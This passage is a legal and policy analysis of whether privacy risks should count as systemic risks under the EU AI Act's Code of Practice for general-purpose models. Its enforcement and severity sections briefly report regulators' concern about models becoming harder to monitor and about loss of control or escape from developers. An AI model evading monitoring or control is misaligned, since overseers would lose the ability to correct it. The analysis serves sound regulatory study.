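The duty to report serious incidents applies whether or not signatories have identified privacy as a systemic risk. They must report to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code sets no minimum number of victims for this kind of incident. Signatories have agreed to report incidents involving their models, even if doubt remains about how the AI Act's definition of a serious incident applies to model providers. If a model output patients' records in breach of the GDPR, its provider would probably have to report it. The incident would then be evidence in the provider's next risk screening.

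The Code can also create privacy problems, because providers need to monitor how people use their models. One way to spot someone profiling thousands of strangers, for example, is to analyse users' conversations. The Code suggests "privacy-preserving logging" for this purpose. It also protects outside evaluators from legal retaliation only if they do not intentionally access sensitive user data in violation of EU law.

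### Records of personal data in training sets

The transparency chapter addresses privacy as it relates to training data. It builds on Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model. Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and must give separate information to companies that build on the model.

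The first draft of the Code required providers to describe to the authorities and to companies building on the model how they processed their training data, including "if and how harmful or private data are filtered". It encouraged providers to consider publishing such information but did not require it. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced the original table with a standard Model Documentation Form. It also allowed the AI Office to request information on behalf of a national authority, only where the authority strictly needs it for its supervisory work.

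Such a record is most useful against memorisation. A company building a medical assistant could ask whether the provider removed health records from the training data, and choose another model if the answer was vague. The company would still learn little about the risk of inference.

### Signatories and enforcement

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* (2025), a page on a personal website, reports that by 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta had refused. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) confirms that most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that refuses must still assess systemic risks under Article 55 and show by other means that it has done so.

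In the first year, the AI Office relied on discussing risk assessments with providers, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require providers to reduce risks. It can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can request access to a model's source code during an evaluation. In principle, the Office could run its own deanonymisation test on a model whose provider had excluded privacy from its risk assessment.

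So far the AI Office has concentrated on subjects other than privacy. Just before its enforcement powers took effect, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office was expected to start with priorities such as safety and security. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said of the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after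 release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of safety incidents. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

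Neither Virkkunen's description nor the topics reported in November include privacy, so there is no sign yet that the AI Office has asked a provider how it screened privacy risks. This is only weak evidence that the AI Office has no interest in the subject, because the public descriptions are short, the additional questions about Article 55 could cover risk screening in general, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what providers submit.

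The AI Office could give privacy more weight without waiting for a new version of the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with its guidance, and Measure 2.1 requires them to consider relevant information from the AI Office when they compile their lists of risks. If the Office published its view that mass deanonymisation is a possible systemic risk, every signatory would have to consider that view in its next full assessment, though each would still make its own decision.

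## Should privacy count among the risks of the most advanced models?

Digital-rights groups and several politicians who negotiated the AI Act wanted every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess risks to fundamental rights, including privacy. The Code's drafters kept privacy off the mandatory list because they read Article 3(65) as covering only risks from the most advanced capabilities, and because they thought other laws dealt better with privacy. Both reasons are fairly convincing for memorisation, but much less so for mass inference.

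### Which risks are "specific to" advanced capabilities?

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs of the drafting groups describe the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the definition of systemic risk. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. On this reading, a provider can ignore a privacy risk that weaker models create to the same degree.

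The Act's negotiators objected in an open letter to Commissioner Virkkunen in March 2025, while the third draft was under discussion. They argued that capability or reach decides which models come under the regime, and that the provider of such a model must then assess all its risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. They compared this with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess a broad list of risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) similarly complained that the drafters tested for advanced capabilities twice, once to select the models and again to select the risks.

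The Act's wording is against the negotiators' view that capability matters only for selecting models. Article 3(65) defines a type of risk, not a type of model, and Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks". A provider therefore has to apply the whole definition to each risk, including the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". On the negotiators' reading, those words would add nothing to the duty in Article 55. Their account of what they intended doesn't remove this problem, because they wrote it nine months after the Act's adoption and courts interpret the adopted text.

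However, under a very strict reading, in which only risks from frontier capabilities count, a provider could have a duty to assess systemic risks but no such risks to assess. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, for example its number of users, even if its training used less computation than the threshold. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that fell below the threshold by the company's own account. R1 was close to the best models of its time, but the Commission could also designate a popular model that was well behind them, and that model might pose no risks from frontier capabilities.

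Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compare three readings of "specific". If the word means that only the most advanced models pose a given type of risk, almost no risk qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. A second reading covers risks from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one they share with ordinary models. Almost every risk then qualifies, because even the ability to write text counts. They reject this second reading because the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are particular to the most advanced models.

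They conclude that a risk is specific if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced models do. This reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with capabilities. It also explains why weapons can be on the Code's list even though weaker models give some help with them. But Hacker and colleagues think the law itself is a mistake, because a very serious risk falls outside the definition if older models pose it equally.

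Their reading is the most convincing, but it doesn't settle which weaker models a provider should use for comparison. A provider that always compares a new model with its previous one might find only a small increase in risk each time, even if the risk has grown greatly over three years.

### Testing memorisation and mass inference

The Code's three essential characteristics of a systemic risk are that it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain.

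Memorisation easily meets the value-chain condition, since every product built on a model inherits the data stored in it. It can also have a significant impact if the data are sensitive and the model has many users. Hacker and colleagues argue that even leaked medical records can affect the "market", which a provider might dispute. Their reasons are that Article 3(65) itself lists harm to fundamental rights as a cause of market impact, and that EU law makes those rights part of the market it regulates.

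Memorisation usually fails the specificity condition, unless a provider's tests show that its more capable models leak significantly more training data. CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued in its comments on the Code's first draft that memorisation grows significantly with a model's capacity. It relied on the early experiments by Carlini and colleagues, but the later results for Gemma 3 suggest that a carefully trained frontier model may leak less than an older, weaker one.

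Mass inference has a better chance of counting among the risks of the most advanced models, because it clearly improves with capability. But GPT-4o, which is far from the most advanced model today, could already profile people accurately and cheaply. The strongest evidence would come from running the same attack on people who were trying to stay anonymous, using both current frontier models and models one or two years older. If the newer models identified many more of these people, the risk would be specific in Hacker and colleagues' sense.

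Mass inference can meet the other two conditions more easily. Unmasking thousands of anonymous critics would seriously affect their fundamental rights, and the model's provider passes this ability on to the companies that build on the model. Those companies can add safeguards but may not, and the same model can refuse profiling requests in one agent and accept most of them in another.

Mass inference therefore qualifies as a systemic risk more easily than memorisation, because it better meets the hardest condition. A provider needs to test its own model before it can be confident that mass inference does not qualify.

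### Do other laws already deal with privacy?

In the third draft of the Code, the drafters wrote that some risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the GDPR, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. CDT replied that each of these laws leaves a gap:

- **The AI Act's rules on systems.** These rules are strictest for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and a general chatbot may not be one. Even for high-risk systems, the developer only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. It usually can't remove personal data from someone else's model.
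- **The DSA.** Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models has no such duty.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The GDPR is the most relevant of these laws. CDT accepts this but argues that nobody yet knows exactly what the GDPR requires of model developers. It gives the example of Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. The Opinion deals with whether a trained model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to the model, though it still applies to the personal data the developer used in training.

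According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining those data from it is insignificant, whether through deliberate extraction or by accident in answer to a query. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and decide case by case. The Board set no numerical limit. Text that almost never appears in one attempt can be likely to appear in a thousand, so the result can depend on how many attempts an authority considers reasonably likely. The Board's list of protective measures is neither compulsory nor complete, and CDT wanted the Code to turn those measures into common practice.

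The Opinion's test is about memorisation, so a model could pass it and still infer where a commenter lives from posts that a user supplies. The GDPR can apply to that use, but the main responsibility would usually lie with whoever runs the search, and a foreign security service looking for critics is unlikely to comply. The GDPR therefore addresses memorisation much better than mass inference, where the developer is often the only party that could test the model before anyone misuses it.

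The drafters' argument also has a more general weakness, which is that the existence of another law isn't enough to justify leaving a risk out. Other laws already prohibit cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but the Code still requires every signatory to assess whether its model helps with them. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories, makes the related point that providers must assess systemic risks even when others have legal duties concerning the same risks.

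A better argument for the drafters is that privacy already has specialised regulators. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues mention that several European data-protection authorities opened investigations into DeepSeek's app and the R1 model. The AI Office could reasonably leave such cases to those authorities. But these investigations began after DeepSeek released the model, whereas the Code requires providers to assess systemic risks before release.

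### Changes to the GDPR

The argument that other laws suffice also depends on what happens to the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The legislators have passed the changes to the AI Act but not those to the GDPR.

The EU governments agreed their negotiating position on data protection on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and make AI training easier. The privacy campaign group noyb condemned the position in *AI* (2026), saying it creates "massive loopholes for AI". The governments still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR had not yet changed. If the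 final law makes it easier to train models on personal data, the GDPR will be a weaker reason for leaving memorisation out of the Code.

### Prohibition as an alternative

Legislators can deal with a privacy harm without adding it to the Code's mandatory list, as they did with non-consensual intimate images. The signatories of *Civil society's urgent warning* wanted providers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of such images. Legislators instead banned the AI systems that produce them, with effect from 2 December 2026.

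The ban covers image models far from the frontier, which the Code could not. Hacker and colleagues point out that these models can produce such pictures, and Article 55 does not apply to them. This supports the drafters' view that a specific law can be the better tool. However, the legislators acted only after the harm had become widespread. Hacker and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which produced such images at scale on the social network X despite the laws that the drafters had relied on in 2025.

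A similar ban on mass inference would be harder to write. An intimate image is recognisable as one, and a developer can block it without losing much of value. Unmasking someone consists of ordinary searching and summarising, and a journalist or fraud investigator may have good reasons to do it. Legislators could ban particular purposes, such as identifying anonymous critics, but a developer often can't tell a user's purpose. For systemic risks, the Code requires developers to test a model in advance and limit its most dangerous uses, and this approach may therefore suit mass inference better than a ban.

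### Severity and evidence

The case for a short list of catastrophic risks is that providers and regulators have limited time and some harms are far worse than others. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, so even an unlikely attack can deserve more attention than a common but mild breach of privacy. In their public statement, the chairs defend a narrow scope on legal grounds and do not make this argument.

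According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the drafters also had a practical reason, which was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The paper objects that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. If the Code follows those frameworks, the companies have in effect chosen which risks the law requires them to assess.

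Critics also doubted the evidence for the risks on the list. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets, argued in its *EU AI Act* (2025) that cyber offence was the only one of the four risks concrete enough to measure and reduce. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from the language models of the time, and called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario". It suggested that the drafters at least move these risks to the optional list until the next review, but did not ask for privacy to replace them.

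An earlier post, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), proposed a different list of risks that included personal data. Its examples were military exploitation of personal data in commercial models and breaches like the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The company called for tests of what models can infer about people and for research into whether chatbots lead users to reveal more about themselves. CDT Europe called the drafters' priorities "backwards" because they put speculative dangers ahead of harms already happening.

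It is no longer fair to call loss of control "science fiction". Models have become far more capable since early 2025, and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and about models that are becoming harder to monitor. The evidence on mass inference has also grown, especially with the deanonymisation experiments of 2026. Anyone who wants privacy on the mandatory list can therefore still argue that there is good evidence for privacy risks, but no longer that evidence for the other risks is missing.

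The greater severity of weapons risks is a good reason to spend more effort on them than on privacy, but a weaker reason to leave privacy out, because Article 3(65) requires a significant impact, not a catastrophic one. The Code also lets providers adjust the depth of an assessment to the size of the risk, so adding privacy to the list would not require them to test for it as thoroughly as for biological weapons.

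### Can many individual harms be systemic?

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. If a bank fails, other banks that lent it money may fail too, and frightened customers may withdraw their savings from healthy banks. A thousand unrelated thefts from bank accounts can cost as much as a bank failure without threatening the financial system.

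Hacker and colleagues regard collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms as one mark of systemic risk. They also list large scale, possible irreversibility, and complex connections through which harm can spread. By this standard, most memorisation is not systemic. If a model reveals 10,000 phone numbers, the harm is roughly the sum of 10,000 individual harms, and one leak does not cause the next. Deanonymisation may also harm people who are never identified. If people learn that a cheap tool can unmask anonymous accounts, whistleblowers and patients who were never targets may stop posting, and everyone loses what they would have written. This effect is plausible but unproven, because the deanonymisation experiments measured how many people a model could identify, not whether others stopped posting.

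The AI Act doesn't require a chain reaction, however. Carey explains that the Act's concept of systemic risk is broader than the one in finance, because it covers harm from models' interaction with society as well as failures inside a connected system. Under Article 3(65), a risk can have a significant impact because of a model's reach alone, and "propagated at scale across the value chain" describes how widely a problem spreads, not whether one failure causes another. The DSA also treats harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk. Many individual harms can therefore add up to a systemic risk in EU law if they meet the other conditions.

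### What other countries and international bodies do

Article 56 of the AI Act requires codes of practice to take account of international approaches. The most relevant is the G7's Hiroshima code, which includes harm to privacy among its risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that the legislators took Recital 110 "intentionally and almost entirely" from the code's first action. One of those colleagues, Laura Caroli, worked on the Act for the European Parliament, so this is good evidence that the close resemblance between the two texts is deliberate.

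CDT points out that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, classed privacy as a systemic risk. That edition also counted privacy violations among the "well established" harms of general-purpose AI. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the Code as well, and the critics used his report to argue that the Code departed from expert opinion. But the report used "systemic" for the broad social effects of AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models, which is almost the opposite of the condition in Article 3(65). The 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier, and its part on systemic risks covered labour markets and human autonomy, with no separate section on privacy.

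California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, covers a much narrower set of risks than the EU's definition. It requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic" risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Exposing private information would therefore not qualify by itself, even if it affected a million people.

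Both sides can therefore cite international practice. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that its drafters took international approaches into account when they chose the four risks, but Article 56 does not oblige them to copy those approaches. The Hiroshima code matters most for interpreting the AI Act because the legislators borrowed from it. It includes a request that organisations address privacy, but it does not require the harm to be specific to advanced capabilities. The EU added that condition.
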